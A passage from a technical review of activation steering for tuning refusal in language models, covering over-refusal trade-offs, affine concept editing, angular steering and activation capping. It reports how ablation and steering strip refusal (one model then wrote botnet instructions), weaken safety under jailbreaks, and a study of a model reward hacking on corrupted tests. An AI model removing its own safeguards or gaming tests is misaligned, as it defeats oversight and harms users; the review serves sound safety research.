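*Genesis Steering* (2026) measured how refusal rises with steering strength on a related model, Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 prompts from OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. With one vector, the model refused 22%, 59%, 99% and 100% of the prompts at strengths of 2, 4, 6 and 8. With another, it refused 22%, 35%, 70% and 92% at the same strengths, and 21% of its answers at strength 8 were degenerate text. Intermediate refusal rates are therefore attainable, but the same strength can give different rates with different vectors, as the 59% and 35% at strength 4 show.

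All these curves are based on yes-or-no labels. Joad and colleagues checked WildGuard against three human annotators on 450 answers to XSTest prompts. When the annotators were unanimous, WildGuard agreed with them 96% of the time. They disagreed on 11% of the answers, often because the answer partly complied. In one case, a model wrote that it could not give specific pest control advice and then offered general information about bed bugs. WildGuard labeled this a refusal.

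### Selectivity and base rates

The gap between the two curves measures selectivity, which is how well the steered model separates harmful from harmless requests:

G(α) = refusal rate − over-refusal rate

A model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless one has a gap (G) of 100 percentage points. A model that refuses everything, or refuses at random, has a gap of zero. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, accuracy is (1 + G)/2, with G written as a fraction, so a gap of zero gives 50% accuracy. This is why Gemma's accuracy falls back to 50% at α = 100, even though most of the vectors then make it refuse every harmful request.

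Joad and colleagues found the largest gap at the lowest strength they tested above zero, so the best setting may be lower still. That strength counts as intermediate only because their range includes a constructed starting point of zero.

The gap has a serious limitation as a guide for deployment. It gives a percentage point of refusal the same weight as a percentage point of over-refusal, but most services receive far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a setting gives a refusal rate of 90% and an over-refusal rate of 10%, a respectable gap of 80 points. Out of 100,000 requests:

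- 100 are harmful, and the model refuses 90 of them.
- 99,900 are harmless, and the model refuses 9,990 of them.

The model refuses 10,080 requests, 99.1% of them harmless. The over-refusal rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of its refusals to be correct. If one request in ten were harmful, half of the refusals would be correct at the original rates. The same setting can therefore be reasonable for a service that attracts a lot of abuse and intolerable for a homework assistant.

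What matters when turning up a setting is the cost of the next step. If b is the share of requests that are harmful, then

extra harmless refusals per extra harmful refusal = (1 − b)/b × (rise in over-refusal rate)/(rise in refusal rate)

With b = 1/1,000, the first factor is 999. If a step raises both refusal rates by five points, the model refuses 999 more harmless requests for each additional harmful request it refuses.

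Whether the step is worth taking also depends on how harmful the prevented answers are. Refusing a thousand harmless questions may be justified if it prevents one dangerous answer about weapons, but may not be if it prevents only one insult. The over-refusal rate also depends heavily on the test. Researchers usually measure it on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Such requests are rare in ordinary traffic, so a rate of 10% on the test may correspond to a much lower rate in everyday use.

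### Requests that resemble harmful ones

Even if such requests are rare overall, some people make them often. Staff at a toxicology laboratory ask about poisons every day, so they would get far more mistaken refusals than the average user.

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering affects requests close to the boundary. For each of four open models, the researchers started with 50 cases in which the model had given harmful help. For each case, a language model wrote 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless neighbours. Five of the neighbours kept the structure of the original request but gave it a harmless purpose, and five reused its key words in a harmless question.

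When the researchers added a refusal vector to every request, the models refused 87% to 96% of the harmful prompts, up from 18% to 40%. They also refused 33% to 72% of the harmless neighbours, up from 1% to 3%. Gemma 3 4B was the least selective, refusing 87% of the harmful prompts and 72% of the harmless neighbours.

General benchmarks can miss over-refusal. CAST, a method that steers a model only when a request produces certain activation patterns, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on the knowledge test MMLU by less than 0.1 points. But it raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones by 26 points.

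### The cost to general ability

Steering every request can also make a model worse at tasks that have nothing to do with refusal. An early demonstration came from O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder to split the activations of Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini into features, looked for those that were active while the model refused a request, and held one of them at a fixed high value during every answer. They compared two values:

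| Measure (%) | Unsteered | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (WildGuard data) | 58 | 91 | 96 |
| Harmless requests refused (WildGuard data) | 6 | 41 | 68 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69 | 59 | 36 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83 | 70 | 36 |

The first step raised refusal by 32 points and over-refusal by 35. The second raised refusal by 5 points and over-refusal by 28, so each point of refusal came with about five times as much over-refusal as before. This ratio also rose with strength in Gemma. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the second step would add about 5,200 refusals of harmless requests for each additional refusal of a harmful one. That estimate assumes ordinary requests are like those in the test, but the test includes harmless prompts that imitate adversarial ones.

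O'Brien and colleagues found that steering lowered benchmark scores even in subjects with no sensitive content. They found no refusals among the answers, so over-refusal didn't cause the drop. On the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, the steered model became strongly biased toward option C.

The researchers then amplified an unrelated feature that made the model discuss Western philosophy. In one answer, the model attributed the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles to Alan Turing. Benchmark scores fell again, in some cases by more than they had with the refusal feature. The loss therefore seems to come from forcing a feature to a high value rather than from a conflict between safety and ability. The researchers used a small autoencoder and suggest that a larger one with more specific features might do less damage.

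A plain system prompt instruction to consider safety did less harm to general ability than steering did, lowering MMLU by less than one point. It raised refusal on the WildGuard data to 70% and over-refusal to 18%, a gap of 51 points, compared with 50 for the feature at 10. On XSTest, however, the model refused 55% of the safe questions with the instruction, compared with 36% with steering.

The trade-off was milder when the team repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with a lower steering value. Refusal rose from 60% to 80% and over-refusal from 3% to 12%, so the gap between them widened by 11 points. Steering at moderate strengths can therefore make a model more selective, though in this case its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, still fell substantially, from 68% to 59%.

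### How the model refuses

The choice of vector affects the wording of refusals more clearly than their number. Joad and colleagues steered a model with each of their vectors and asked it how to steal money from an old lady. With the vector for requests that treat the model as human, it replied that it was an AI and could not steal. With the vector for incomplete requests, it replied that it didn't understand and asked for more context. With the general safety vector, it refused, saying that stealing is illegal and immoral.

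A judge model then sorted refusals by stated reason, using 25 harmful prompts per vector. On Gemma, both vectors for impossible requests produced refusals that cited the model's limitations in every case. On Llama and Qwen, the vector for humanizing requests mostly produced refusals that cited safety instead, so control over refusal style varies by model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise found that separate vectors for missing knowledge and for safety changed the stated reason for a refusal, and that the effect on the refusal rate was largest in Llama models and smaller in Gemma.

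In a product, the reason a model gives for refusing matters. Someone who asks for help with a crime and is told that the request was unclear may rephrase it, and someone who gets the same explanation for a harmless question does not learn why the model declined.

The categories also differ in topic, so a vector might reflect the topic rather than the reason for refusing. Joad and colleagues tested this on Gemma by rewriting the prompts used to derive a vector, keeping the topic but changing the reason to refuse. When they turned harmful requests into requests beyond the model's capabilities, refusals that cited those limits rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Turning harmful requests into unclear ones produced no similar rise (14 before, 11 after), perhaps because the model still detected the harm. The reason for refusing can therefore be partly separated from the topic.

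The team used sparse autoencoders to find what the vectors have in common. They ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. At each of three layers in Gemma, between 878 and 893 of the top 1,000 features were the same for all 11 categories. The remaining features corresponded to particular styles or subjects, such as legal disclaimers. On this account, the vectors are different mixtures of a shared core, which determines whether the model refuses, and specialised features, which shape what it writes. However, the top 1,000 features are a broad basis for defining a core, since the researchers used only ten at a time for steering.

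Steering with those ten features reproduced the trade-off on Gemma. With the general safety category, refusal rose from 66% to 89% to 100% at strengths of 10, 30 and 60, and over-refusal rose from 49% to 70% to 100%. Joad and colleagues describe the increase as monotonic on both models they tested, but this isn't true of their figures for Llama. With the features for incomplete requests, refusal of harmful prompts fell from 97% to 77% as the strength increased from 1.0 to 1.2. With the features for help with crimes, the model at the highest strength refused 98% of harmless requests but only 59% of harmful ones.

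### Why different vectors act alike

A shared set of features is one explanation for the common trade-off, and another comes from tracing what a refusal vector does after it enters the residual stream. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced these effects in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They treated each model as a network of connections between its components and estimated how much each connection contributes to the change in the output. When they kept the steered values in only the most important 8% to 11% of connections and reset the rest to their unsteered values, they recovered 85% of the steering effect.

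In Gemma and Llama, the researchers compared a difference-in-means vector with two others trained by different methods. The three vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections they relied on overlapped by about 90% or more. The connections identified for one vector also carried most of the effect of the others. Random sets of twice as many connections recovered less than 10% of the effect.

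Refusal vectors work mostly by changing the information that attention heads copy between tokens, and much less by changing the attention scores. Each attention block contains several heads, and each head computes scores that determine which earlier tokens it draws on, then copies information from those tokens into the residual stream. When Cheng and colleagues froze all attention scores in the steered models at their unsteered values, steering lost only 9% of its effectiveness on average. Freezing the copied information instead reduced its effectiveness by 64%. In Gemma, the vector's direct contribution to one head corresponded to words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding".

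This may explain over-refusal, though the researchers didn't test that. Apart from rescaling, the vector's direct contribution to each head is the same for every request. It therefore adds the same signal of prohibition to harmless and harmful requests, without making the model examine either more closely. The researchers also built all their vectors to separate harmful from harmless requests and applied them at one layer per model, so vectors for incomplete or impossible requests might affect the model through other pathways.

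### Lowering over-refusal

Many developers would rather turn refusal down, because their models decline harmless requests. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested five ways of doing this on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used a difference-in-means vector, three trained vectors, and a form of ablation that removes a direction for mistaken refusals while trying to spare the one for justified refusals. To protect justified refusals when using the four vectors, they added harmful requests paired with refusals to the training data.

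They then checked for three kinds of side effect:

- Loss of general ability, measured by MMLU, GSM8K and the fluency of the text.
- Harmful answers to plainly harmful requests.
- Harmful answers to the same requests under attack, when a jailbreak prompt (text intended to get past a model's safeguards) precedes them. The team combined 25 such prompts with 100 harmful requests.

The table shows results before and after difference-in-means steering. An answer counts as safe if the classifier Llama Guard 2 did not label it harmful.

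| Model | Harmless OR-Bench requests refused (%) | Safe answers to plain harmful requests (%) | Safe answers under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 → 42 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48 → 14 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36 → 5 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65 → 46 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

Over-refusal fell in every model, and behaviour on plainly harmful requests changed by at most 8 points. Under attack, however, the share of safe answers dropped by 15 to 28 points. The other methods also reduced safety under attack, with drops of 5 to 30 points across all 20 combinations of method and model. General ability mostly held up, although one trained vector cut Qwen's MMLU score from 62% to 33%. Adding refusals of harmful requests to the training data made little difference to these results.

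Goyal and Daumé attribute the loss to where the requests lie in activation space. In a two-dimensional projection of Qwen's activations, harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt were much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests were. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests in that region will also do so for harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt. The projection leaves out most of the activation space, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

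The S-shaped response to steering strength also offers a partial explanation, because the same push changes a rate of 97% less than one of 55%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rate of safe answers to plain requests fell from 97% to 93%. The same reduction in log-odds would lower the rate under attack from 55% to 33%, which accounts for most of the observed fall to 27%. For Llama 3.2 3B, the calculation predicts 80% under attack, close to the actual 77%. It fails for Qwen, which lost far more safety under attack than its small change on plain requests would predict, and for Gemma, which became safer on plain requests but less safe under attack. Something specific to disguised requests must be affecting those two models.

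The researchers chose the steering strength in a way that could not have revealed the problem. For each method with an adjustable strength, they picked the value that maximised compliance with harmless requests minus compliance with harmful ones. This difference is also the measure of selectivity, and they calculated it using requests that contained no attacks. A developer could add known jailbreak prompts when choosing the strength, but Goyal and Daumé warn that the chosen value may not protect against new ones.

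## Adding a push, setting a level or imposing a limit

Plain addition is a poor way to set a level of refusal because requests start at different points along the refusal direction, and the same push leaves them just as far apart. Affine concept editing moves every request to the same point, which makes refusal more uniform but removes part of what lets the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Other methods rotate activations, scale them, or change only those that leave a set range. Rotation produced answers between refusal and compliance in one study but gave erratic results for sycophancy in another.

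### Affine concept editing

Marshall and colleagues proposed affine concept editing (ACE), in which α sets where an activation ends up instead of how far it moves. The method removes the part of an activation v that lies along the refusal vector r, puts back the part that an average complying example has, and then adds α times r:

v′ = v − proj(v) + proj(r⁻) + αr

Here proj(x) is the part of x that lies along r, and r⁻ is the average activation over examples without refusal. The part of x perpendicular to r does not change.

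The first two terms alone are directional ablation, which sets the component along r to zero. This makes sense only if zero means "no refusal", and Marshall and colleagues see no reason to assume that it does. Typical activations are often far from zero, and most behaviours are present to some degree by default. The term proj(r⁻) moves the zero point to where complying examples are. A function with such a constant term is called affine, which gives the method its name.

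Two requirements fix the length of r. At α = 0, steered activations should have the same average position along r as complying examples, and at α = 1 they should have the same average position as refusing examples, whose mean is r⁺. The formula meets the first requirement as it stands. The second requires that

proj(r⁻) + r = proj(r⁺)

so r = r⁺ − r⁻, the ordinary difference-in-means vector at its original length. One unit of α is then always the distance between the two averages. This avoids the arbitrary scales of plain addition.

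Suppose, for example, that complying examples average 2 along the refusal direction and refusing examples average 10, so r has length 8. A harmless request starts at 3 and a harmful one at 9.

| Intervention | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 9 |
| Add half the vector | 7 | 13 |
| Directional ablation | 0 | 0 |
| ACE at α = 0 | 2 | 2 |
| ACE at α = 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| ACE at α = 1 | 10 | 10 |

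Adding half the vector puts the harmful request well beyond the average refusing example, but the harmless one only a little past the midpoint. To bring both to 6 by addition, a developer would have to raise the harmless request by 3 and lower the harmful one by 3, whereas ACE does this with one setting.

The table also shows why ablation can go wrong. Ablation moves both requests to 0, which is slightly outside the range of normal activations in this case. If the two averages were 50 and 58, it would move every activation by more than six times the distance between complying and refusing. Marshall and colleagues found that ablation was too strong for Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. After ablation, the model produced strings of digits and word fragments. With ACE at α = 0, it wrote coherent instructions for building a botnet.

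### How uniform the control is

Marshall and colleagues tested ACE on ten open models, including Llama 3 70B. They applied it to every token at the output of one layer near the middle of each model, and chose that layer by inspecting the results. A judge model, also Llama 3 70B, labelled each answer to a set of harmful and harmless prompts as a refusal or not. If steering were perfectly standardized, a model would refuse harmful and harmless prompts at the same rate at every setting.

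The curves were closer together with ACE than with plain addition, even on models where no method fully controlled refusal, but they did not coincide. On Llama 3 8B, the researchers describe control as nearly perfectly standardized at α = −0.5 and α = 1.5. Both values are outside the interval from 0 to 1 that the derivation was meant to cover, and at these settings the model almost always complies or almost always refuses. Two S-shaped curves necessarily come together at their ends, so agreement there is little evidence of agreement at the intermediate levels that a caution setting needs.

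The remaining gap may be partly because r does not capture all of the model's information about whether a request is harmful. ACE leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, and later layers can still use it. The researchers tried LEACE, a more thorough method of erasing a concept, but it did not improve standardization and often made it worse.

Later tests suggest that the benefit of the affine correction depends on the model. In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) chose steering directions automatically and compared ACE with ordinary ablation for removing refusal. Gemma 2 9B gave harmful answers to 78% of harmful requests with ACE and about 46% with ablation. Qwen 2.5 72B did so for 57% with ACE and about 89% with ablation. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the correction, because ablation acted on every layer and ACE on only one.

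ACE may also have fewer side effects than plain addition. One score in the benchmark *SteeringSafety* (2025) measures how much refusal changes per unit of change in other behaviours. ACE scored between 4.0 and 9.7, and contrastive activation addition scored close to zero. But another difference-in-means method scored between 4.6 and 7.6 without the affine correction, so the correction probably doesn't account for most of ACE's advantage.

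Stronger steering does not always have a stronger effect, either. Siu and colleagues used ACE to restore refusal in five models that had lost it, three through ablation and two through fine-tuning by hobbyists who wanted uncensored models. At α = 1, the rate of harmful answers fell by 10 to 20%, with little increase in refusals of harmless prompts. At α = 2 and α = 3, the effect became inconsistent in all five models, and Gemma 2 9B gave harmful answers more often than it did without steering.

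Siu and colleagues conclude that either refusal is not a simple linear or affine function of activations, or difference in means fails to find the right direction. The settings could also explain the result. Since α = 1 corresponds to the average for harmful prompts, α = 3 moves activations past that average by twice the distance between α = 0 and α = 1, and the model may not behave consistently that far out. The result is therefore stronger evidence against extrapolating beyond α = 1 than against grading between 0 and 1.

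### What a standardized setting erases

In the single-axis example, the harmless request starts 6 units below the harmful one. This distance is how the model represents the difference in harmfulness between them. Addition preserves the distance, while ACE reduces it to zero.

Suppose the model refuses whenever the position is above 8. With half the vector added, it answers the harmless request, which is at 7, and refuses the harmful one, which is at 13. With ACE, it answers both requests at any level up to 8 and refuses both above that. If standardization were perfect, the refusal rate would equal the over-refusal rate at every α.

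On one axis, plain addition lets a developer move the risk threshold, which ACE does not. Pushing every request up by 4 has the same effect as lowering the refusal threshold from 8 to 4, because either way the model refuses exactly the requests that started above 4.

This works only if the starting position is a good measure of risk. A harmless request that resembles a harmful one may also start high, and a modest push will then make the model refuse it. ACE doesn't correct this error, because it overrides the positions of both obvious and borderline requests.

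ACE's imperfection is partly useful, because the model is still using some information about the request wherever the curves for harmful and harmless prompts remain apart.

### Rotating activations in a plane

Rotation also sets activations to a chosen value, but that value is an angle. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) conclude that steering should change an activation's direction and leave its length alone. Activations grow longer from layer to layer, so a steering strength that suits one layer may be too weak or too strong for another. The rescaling before each block also removes most of the information in an activation's length.

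A rotation takes place in a plane, which Vu and Nguyen defined with two axes. The first axis, b₁, is a difference-in-means vector for refusal. They computed a candidate at each of two points in every layer and kept the one most similar to all the others. For the second axis, b₂, they ran a principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, on the candidates. They took the first component and removed its overlap with b₁.

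To steer to an angle θ, the method takes out the part of the activation that lies in this plane and replaces it with a vector of the same length at the chosen angle:

h′ = h − proj_P(h) + |proj_P(h)| · (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

Here proj_P(h) is the part of h in the plane. If that part has coordinates (3, 4), its length is 5. Steering to 0° gives (5, 0), which is fully aligned with refusal. Steering to 90° gives (0, 5), and steering to 180° gives (−5, 0). An activation at (−6, 8) has length 10 and goes to (10, 0), (0, 10) and (−10, 0) at the same angles. Like ACE, rotation overrides an activation's original direction, but each activation keeps its own length.

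An adaptive variant rotates only activations that already point towards refusal, which preserves more of the model's existing distinction between harmful and harmless requests. In the example, it would rotate (3, 4) but not (−6, 8). Activations from harmful and harmless prompts mostly fell on opposite sides of zero along the refusal direction, so this rule leaves the activations from many harmless requests unchanged.

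### Answers at intermediate angles

Vu and Nguyen applied the adaptive variant at every layer of six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They tested 104 harmful prompts in 10-degree steps around the circle. In each model, one arc of angles produced many refusals and the opposite arc produced many harmful answers. As a control, they repeated the test in a random plane, where the angle had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models.

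A judge model also sorted the answers into refusals, which declined outright; redirections, which offered something harmless instead; indirect answers, which began reluctantly but still gave what the user had asked for; and direct answers, which complied. In five models, refusals dominated the centre of the refusing arc. Further away, redirections replaced them, followed by direct or indirect answers. Gemma 2 9B showed the same trend only weakly.

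The paper illustrates this with one prompt asking Qwen 2.5 7B for a hoax website that spreads panic. The table's second column, calculated from the formula, gives the share of the activation's in-plane length that points towards refusal.

| Angle | Share towards refusal (cos θ) | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0.94 | Refuses and offers to help with a legitimate website |
| 300° | 0.50 | Proposes a website that teaches people to spot misinformation |
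| 100° | −0.17 | Says it won't make a real site, then describes a fictional hoax about a health alert |
| 200° | −0.94 | Drafts a convincing hoax about a new virus |

The same model gave four different answers to the same request, and the answers became less cautious as the refusal component shrank. At least for this prompt, a refusal vector can therefore produce answers between refusal and full compliance, which refusal rates alone can't show.

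Intermediate answers are not always cautious. The answer at 300° is safe and helpful, while the one at 100° has a disclaimer but still provides harmful material. Both lie between the refusing and complying arcs, on opposite sides of the circle, so a developer who turned the setting from refusal towards compliance could get very different behaviour on the way, depending on the direction of the turn.

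Refusal also can't change monotonically over a full circle, because it has to return to its starting value after 360 degrees. To use rotation as a dial, a developer would have to pick the half of the circle with better intermediate answers and mark its two ends. The steering tests didn't include harmless requests, so they don't measure how over-refusal changes with the angle.

### Rotation compared with addition and ablation

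Vu and Nguyen describe rotation as a generalization of older methods. Suppose software rescales every activation to a fixed length after steering. Adding a multiple of the refusal vector then only turns the activation towards or away from that vector, within the plane that contains both. If h⊥ is the part of h at right angles to the refusal direction d, which has length one, the angle to d after addition is

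θ = arctan(|h⊥| / (h · d + α))

taken between 0° and 180°. A large positive α brings this angle close to 0°, a large negative one brings it close to 180°, and neither quite gets there. Ablation always gives 90°. Both are therefore rotations, one with a limited range and the other with a single setting.

Angular steering does not strictly include addition and ablation as special cases, because it rotates all activations in one fixed plane, while the older methods turn each activation in its own plane, which depends on the activation's direction. When rotation was allowed to use each activation's own plane, it performed almost identically to carefully tuned addition. With either method, Llama 3.1 8B steered towards compliance gave harmful answers to 82% of harmful prompts, and Gemma 2 9B to 62.5%.

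The fixed plane mainly makes the text more stable. Vu and Nguyen used the unsteered model to measure the perplexity of the steered answers. Perplexity is low when a model can easily predict a text. In the fixed plane, the perplexity of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers never rose above 2.7, and a ten-degree turn changed it by 0.06 on average. In the activations' own planes, it reached 33 and changed by 2.4 per turn on average. This is good evidence that text quality changes smoothly in the fixed plane, but not necessarily that refusal does. Gemma's perplexity was even steadier in the fixed plane, but the rotation also had the least effect on its behaviour there.

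Small models were less stable. Without the adaptive rule, both 3-billion-parameter models produced incoherent text over a wide range of rotation angles, and the smaller Qwen model inserted Chinese refusal phrases into answers to English prompts. Vu and Nguyen suspect that a small model must represent several features in the same plane, so a rotation changes them all together.

### Scaling for a monotonic response

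Rotation did much worse in a test of sycophancy. In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for a single setting that could make a model more or less inclined to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on three sets of multiple-choice questions. They counted an answer as honest if it matched the option the model chose when the prompt contained no user opinion.

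For each of the nine combinations of model and dataset, the researchers recorded the largest rise and fall in the honesty rate, in percentage points, over all settings. They also computed the rank correlation between setting and honesty, which is 1 if honesty always rises with the setting and −1 if it always falls. The table shows averages.

| Method | Largest rise in honesty | Largest fall in honesty | Rank correlation |
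|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 2.2 | 11.8 | −0.29 |
| Plain addition | 8.2 | 15.5 | −0.12 |
| Examples in the prompt | 11.7 | 6.3 | +0.46 |
| PCA-guided scaling | 13.5 | 18.0 | +0.92 |

The rank correlation is a slightly unfair test of rotation, since a smooth rise and fall around a circle would also score badly. But the individual results were also too erratic for the angle to be a usable control, with abrupt changes in one model and almost none in another. On one dataset, Gemma 2 9B was honest in 39% of answers at 0°, 4% at −30° and 15% at −90°, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed between 11% and 14% at all the angles reported.

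The alternative that Chen and colleagues propose, PCA-guided activation scaling, multiplies what is already in the activation instead of adding to it. The researchers built 200 pairs of prompts that end in the same answer letter. In one prompt of each pair the letter stands for the user's preferred option, and in the other for the model's own choice. They computed the difference in activations for every pair and used PCA to find the 100 or 150 directions in which these differences vary most. The method then splits each activation into a part s inside this subspace and a remainder q outside it, and scales them by different amounts:

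h′ = μ + β²s + βq

The reference point μ is the average of the paired differences, and s and q add up to h − μ. At β = 1 nothing changes. At β = 1.5 the part inside the subspace is multiplied by 2.25 and the remainder by 1.5, so the part inside the subspace becomes larger relative to the remainder. At β = 0.5 it becomes smaller relative to the remainder.

The formula magnifies the component in the subspace whichever way it points, so it does not specify a direction from sycophancy to honesty. Chen and colleagues do not explain why a larger β should make answers more honest. They rely on the observation that it did so in all three models, with some local reversals. The pattern also appeared in free-form answers, where raising β increased Qwen's honesty rate from 58% to 87% on one dataset, but these tests used only 30 examples per setting.

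Small changes to the method removed most of the monotonicity. Scaling the subspace by β^1.5 instead of β² reduced the rank correlation to 0.32, and scaling it by β^2.5 reduced it to 0.14. Using a less suitable layer gave 0.18, and a different number of directions gave 0.09. An automatic procedure chose the layer and the number of directions, so sensitivity to these choices is not necessarily an obstacle to using the method. But monotonic control here seems to depend on a particular configuration. The study did not test refusal, so a developer would have to check for monotonicity again there.

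### Acting only outside a set range

All the methods so far, except adaptive rotation, change every activation. Another option is to leave activations alone unless they go too far. With p for the position of an activation along a direction v of length one, and τ for the limit, the two basic versions are:

- A cap, h ← h − max(0, p − τ)v, which brings positions above τ down to τ.
- A floor, h ← h + max(0, τ − p)v, which brings positions below τ up to τ.

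For the example requests at 3 and 9, a cap at 6 gives 3 and 6, and a floor at 6 gives 6 and 9. The adjustable setting is now the limit τ rather than a strength.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) introduced this method in *The Assistant Axis*. They called it activation capping, although the version they used is a floor. The researchers had three models answer questions as themselves and in the roles of 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester or a ghost. They then subtracted the average activation for role-play from the average for ordinary answers to get a direction they call the assistant axis. Models drifted away from the assistant end in emotional conversations and discussions of the model's own nature, and were more likely to give harmful answers when they were far from that end.

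The researchers measured where activations usually lie along the axis and tried setting the floor at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th gave the best balance of safety and ability. They found that they had to apply the floor at several neighbouring layers, and used 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

With these settings, the rate of harmful responses to 1,100 persona-based jailbreak prompts fell by nearly 60%. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. The jailbreaks originally succeeded 65% to 88% of the time, so a 60% reduction would still leave success rates of roughly 26% to 35%. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the percentile using the same kinds of test, so the result may be somewhat worse on new prompts.

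The floor often changed the content of an answer instead of producing a refusal. In one conversation, a prompt told Qwen to play a broker of inside information. With the floor, the model still accepted the role but either suggested ethical alternatives or declined. In another, Llama without the floor endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With the floor, its reply identified signs of a crisis and encouraged the user to seek contact with other people. These replies are close to what caution within an answer should look like, but they come from individual conversations with simulated users.

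A floor along the refusal direction would be less suitable as a caution setting. If the model refuses everything above 8, a floor at 6 changes no decisions, and a floor at 9 makes it refuse every request. If the chance of refusal rises more gradually, the floor would give every request the same minimum chance of refusal, including requests for a recipe. The assistant axis is a better place for a limit because ordinary answers are mostly near the desired end. Even there, a floor at the 25th percentile probably affects many ordinary answers, because it is close to their average position.

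### Limits compared with addition

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) tested limits and addition along the same direction. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring instead of solving the task. The researchers gave Qwen 3.5 27B a set of 30 programming tasks with corrupted tests, which the model could pass only by cheating, and ran each task twice. They used the original versions of the tasks to check whether the model could still program. All figures are percentages of 60 runs.

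| Intervention | Tasks hacked | Original tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 75 |
| Cap at 0 | 10 | 75 |
| Cap at −4 | 5 | 77 |
| Cap at −8 | 3 | 77 |
| Cap at −12 | 0 | 72 |
| Addition of −2 | 3 | 72 |
| Addition of −4 | 2 | 70 |
| Addition of −6 | 0 | 77 |

Lowering the cap reduced hacking step by step, as a graded setting should. Addition cut hacking to 3% even at the weakest strength tested, so any intermediate levels of hacking must occur at strengths between 0 and −2. The differences in the share of original tasks solved are too small to favour either method with so few runs.

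Meek and colleagues argue that a cap should nevertheless be safer in principle, because it makes smaller changes, leaves many tokens untouched and guarantees that activations stay on one side of a known boundary. These are reasons to expect fewer side effects over a long task, but the results don't yet show this advantage. Floors did worse than addition. When the researchers steered towards reasoning that cites written rules against reward hacking, the strongest floor left hacking at 10%, while addition brought it down to 3%.

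Choosing a limit requires data on how activations are distributed. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a limit on the angle between an activation and a direction for coherent English. The researchers recorded this angle while a model described a concept and while it acted the concept out, then set the limit halfway between the tails of the two distributions.

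Such a limit may not suit other tasks. When Meek and colleagues moved from programming to questions in ordinary language, the activations were distributed differently, and they had to set aside 91 of their 400 examples to choose new settings. They chose a floor of 40, compared with at most 16.5 for programming. The same value of τ can therefore be strict in one domain and have almost no effect in another.

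## How many directions are needed to control refusal

Most of the methods described so far steer along a single direction, which is enough to turn safety refusals on and off. Using several directions does not give finer control, and removing more than one can make the text incoherent. Extra directions are mainly useful for covering refusals that have other causes, such as missing knowledge or an instruction to refuse. The directions for different kinds of refusal are distinct, but their effects overlap, so making a model less cautious about harm can also make it more willing to invent facts.

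### From one direction to a subspace

A steering subspace consists of all combinations of k independent directions, and k is its rank. To build one, Wang and colleagues start from pairs of texts with and without a behaviour and subtract the activations within each pair. They then summarise the resulting difference vectors with k directions, using one of three methods:

- K-Means sorts the difference vectors into k clusters and takes the average of each cluster. With k = 1, this is the ordinary difference in means.
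- PCA first subtracts the overall average from the difference vectors, then finds the k directions in which they vary most.
- Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the k directions that account for most of the vectors' total size, without subtracting the average.

The choice of method matters even for one direction. Suppose four pairs give the differences (4, 2), (4, 1), (4, −1) and (4, −2). K-Means and SVD both return the first axis, along which all four pairs shift by 4. PCA removes this shared shift and returns the second axis, along which the differences vary. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) likewise explains that the mean recovers a shift common to all pairs, while PCA returns the direction of greatest variance, which may be different.

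Adding k directions gives each its own strength:

h ← h + α₁v₁ + … + α_k v_k

Once the strengths are fixed, the sum is just one vector, so this is ordinary addition with a wider choice of vectors. Ablation changes more as the rank rises, because it deletes everything in the activation that lies within the subspace. If the directions have length one and are at right angles to each other,

h ← h − (v₁ · h)v₁ − … − (v_k · h)v_k

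Ablating the first axis turns an activation of (3, 4, 5) into (0, 4, 5), and ablating the first two turns it into (0, 0, 5). This also removes any other information the model stores along those axes.

Rank, the number of directions, is a poor substitute for steering strength because it only changes in whole steps, while a developer can raise the strength from 0.50 to 0.51. Adding a second direction also does not necessarily produce more of the same behaviour, since it may correspond to a topic or a writing style. With K-Means, the subspace for k = 3 may not even contain the one for k = 2, because the clusters change with k.

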